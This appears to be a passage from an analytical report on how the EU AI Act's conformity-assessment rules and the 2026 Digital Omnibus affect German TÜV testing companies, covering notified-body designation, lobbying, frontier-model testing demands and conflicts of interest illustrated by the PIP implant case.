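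All the other listed uses, such as education, credit scoring and recruitment, need only internal control. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants checks its own quality management and technical documentation. No outside body has to assess the tool before sale, even if the provider has followed no harmonised standard.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
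| Tumour detection in CT scans | Notified body for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Mood recognition in a call centre | Provider if it has applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for the police | Provider if it has applied harmonised standards, otherwise the market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranking of job applicants | Provider | 2 December 2027 |

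Bühler told the Bundestag in 2022 that an independent body must check data sets and algorithms to ensure that AI does not discriminate. Applicant ranking is an obvious case for such checks, but the TÜV-Verband lost that argument. The scan software and the ranking tool are treated differently partly because of the physical danger, but also because medical devices, unlike recruitment software, had notified bodies long before the AI Act.

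### What the 2026 amendments changed

The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for the listed uses by 16 months and those for AI in products by a year.

The omnibus also reduces the TÜV companies' work under the Act by taking machinery out of its normal procedure. The Commission is to write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, so TÜV companies will still assess some machines with AI, but under machinery law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a similar move for medical devices, which would matter more to the TÜV companies, but the omnibus did not change how the Act treats those devices.

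Another change narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only shortens the waiting time for a lift does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger people. Products already on the market are also exempt from the AI requirements until their design changes significantly. A maker that launches its scan software before August 2028 can go on selling it under this exemption, though software may soon need such a change.

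Delays in writing standards could increase the need for outside assessment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. If they are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission does not adopt its own specifications instead, providers of new biometric systems will need an outside assessment.

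The lack of AI standards could also send more manufacturers to notified bodies. Some product laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI requirements. But under the same paragraph, an AI component alone does not oblige a manufacturer to choose a notified body. The two rules are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing, and manufacturers and testing companies have opposite interests in how the authorities interpret them.

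### How a TÜV company can qualify

A body already notified under one of the eleven product laws may check the AI requirements without a new designation only if the authority that notified it has already examined its independence, integrity and competence, and whether it has enough staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. A body approved years ago for ordinary medical devices may struggle to meet the staffing condition.

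Such bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble to the omnibus, their interim power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the AI rules for products begin to apply. Article 43 itself sets only the application deadline. A TÜV company that wants to be sure it can assess AI products in August 2028 therefore needs to be designated by then.

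Under the omnibus, a body with designations under several product laws has to apply only once for an AI designation that covers all of them. Where the product law provides for it, the body can combine its applications under that law and the AI Act. By default, the authority responsible for the product law handles the combined application. For medical devices in Germany, that is the ZLG, a Bonn-based agency of the federal states, unless Germany chooses another authority. The German government's bill to implement the AI Act gives the central role in market surveillance to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks.

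Applicants choose codes from a list to show what they can assess. For the scan software, a TÜV company would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for machine learning on images and video. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents fall under the code for emerging technologies. Experience with X-ray machines is not enough for these assessments, so a testing company could use the lab's methods.

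In an undated advertisement for its Attestation of Conformity service, TÜV SÜD wrote that the procedures for establishing and designating notified bodies for AI were still under way. TÜV SÜD can sell this voluntary attestation in the meantime, but it does not replace an assessment by a notified body.

### What the companies stand to gain

The TÜV companies publicly argue for assessing AI on grounds of safety and trust. In his 2022 statement, Bühler argued that companies could market their innovations more successfully and consumers could trust that AI systems were safe. The commercial motives are mostly inferred from the law and the market.

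Keeping existing customers is probably the most important reason, and it would apply even if the Act brought the TÜV companies no new ones. Because the AI requirements are part of the product assessment, a notified body that cannot check them cannot complete the assessment. The maker of the scan software would have to take the whole product to another body, and might take its other devices there too.

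The TÜV companies can also win new business. The Act covers providers outside the EU if they sell in the EU, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). TÜV groups with offices in Asia and America can offer the assessment to manufacturers there.

Both kinds of business require test methods. If the five companies developed them separately, each would pay for similar work. The market does not open until December 2027, and its size depends on unfinished standards. Sharing the cost through the lab limits what each company can lose. It also lets TÜV Thüringen use methods it could hardly afford to develop alone.

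The founders also had to consider competitors. The testing company DEKRA set up CertifAI with the city of Hamburg and PwC Germany, an auditing firm that already has many large companies as clients. In Austria, TRUSTIFAI helped produce an audit catalogue that TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) presented in September 2025, together with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg. The catalogue covers secure software development, the functional trustworthiness of the AI, and ethics and data protection. A provider may choose a notified body in another member state, so TÜV AUSTRIA could compete for German customers if it obtained a designation.

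### What the TÜV-Verband asked for

Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), the association's entry on the Act, lists two requests that would directly help its members. The association wants authorities to extend existing notifications under product law to cover AI, and it opposes double notification. It also calls for the highest possible level of protection, especially in areas such as medicine and transport, and stresses the contribution of independent assessments. In June and November 2024 it sent three statements on the subject to members of the Bundestag, and two of these also went to federal ministries.

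The association got part of what it wanted. The omnibus spares notified bodies repeated applications and lets some of them start with their existing notifications, but they still need a designation under the AI Act. It is unclear how much the association contributed to this, because fewer procedures also suited the Commission, which wanted to simplify the law, and manufacturers who need enough notified bodies to choose from.

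The association's total lobbying budget of just over €1.1 million is a poor measure of how much it lobbies on AI, because its main Lobbyregister entry lists 64 legislative projects, including the rules for medical devices and the inspection of autonomous vehicles.

### Testing frontier models

On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband also called for compulsory tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, before they reach the market, citing recent safety incidents. The AI Act already imposes duties on the developers of these models, with extra ones for models that pose a systemic risk, but it does not require a notified body to examine a model before release. The association said public authorities could carry out the tests or commission independent testing organisations to do so. It wanted more resources for the EU's AI Office and for the AI Safety and Security Institute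 in Berlin, and no further weakening of the Act.

Dirk Stenkamp made the demand, and his company, TÜV NORD, could receive such commissions. According to the TÜV-Verband, its members had elected him president in June.

The lab joined the campaign with a white paper written with the TÜV-Verband, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*. The paper calls for independent tests, Europe's own testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework. According to *Frontier-KI*, a November 2026 summary in the magazine *manage it*, the tests would take place during development and before release, with further evaluation in use. Testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of industries such as energy and transport. The magazine notes that this is a political demand and that no such general duty to test exists.

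The division of labour in the proposal makes sense, because a TÜV engineer may know better than a specialist in language models what happens when an AI agent gives a power station the wrong command. The case for TÜV companies testing the models themselves is weaker, because experience with lifts and medical devices does not show that a company can find dangerous capabilities in a frontier model.

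The white paper also makes the lab harder to regard as a purely technical organisation, because the lab endorsed a political demand that could bring work to the lab's owners.

### Paid by the companies they assess

The TÜV companies would profit from the compulsory tests their association demands. The demand may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell tests. Providers would also usually pay the TÜV companies that assess them, a second conflict of interest that could affect every assessment.

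TÜV Rheinland's work for the breast implant maker PIP is a warning of what an assessment can miss. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited PIP eight times, always by appointment. They never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice rejected her claim in 2017, after the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make such checks.

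That left open whether patients can ever claim damages. In 2020, the German court held in a case brought by a health insurer that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients if it breaches its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it, and a French criminal court convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

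The PIP case shows that an assessment is worth little if the auditors rely on what the manufacturer chooses to show them, though it does not prove that they were lenient because PIP was paying. An AI provider could submit one version of a model and sell another, or leave out bad test results. The Act allows a notified body to run its own tests, which would help if it did so often enough. The Act also provides for periodic audits, but does not expressly require unannounced ones. The scan software would be subject to unannounced audits under medical device law, but the call-centre software would not.

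Defenders of the system can point to Article 31 of the Act, which extends to AI the usual bans on notified bodies designing or selling products, or giving advice that conflicts with their role. Notified bodies must also be independent of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the AI system. They need their own staff with knowledge of AI and data, and normally have to carry liability insurance.

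These rules deal well with a testing company that wants to advise a provider and then certify the result. Insurance helps ensure there is money for victims if a court finds the assessor liable. But Article 31 still lets the provider choose and pay its assessor.

The European Union adopted a different arrangement for a small group of systems. The AI Office supervises certain AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the body answers to the Commission, so it has less reason to please the provider. The TÜV-Verband's idea of publicly commissioned tests of frontier models could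 have the same advantage, depending on who selects the testers.

### Cost and capacity

An outside assessment costs providers money and may involve a long wait. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements of a typical system worth about €170,000. It made these estimates before anyone had agreed on test methods. The burden is heaviest for small companies that sell few copies. The omnibus lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

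*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the broader objection that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only postpones the problem. If this is right, removing the notified bodies would not solve it, because a provider that assesses its own system must meet the same requirements.

Notified bodies have run short of capacity before. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for moving older medical devices to the new regulation, in some cases until the end of 2028, partly because notified bodies could not assess them all in time. Some of the same bodies are now supposed to assess AI as well.

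The TÜV side blames much of the potential shortage on the authorities. In its June 2026 paper on accreditation, the TÜV-Verband asked for accreditation bodies to be ready when they are needed under a new law, and it opposes double notification for the same reason. Faster procedures would help testing companies that already have the necessary staff. The others would still have to compete with AI developers for assessors who understand machine learning.
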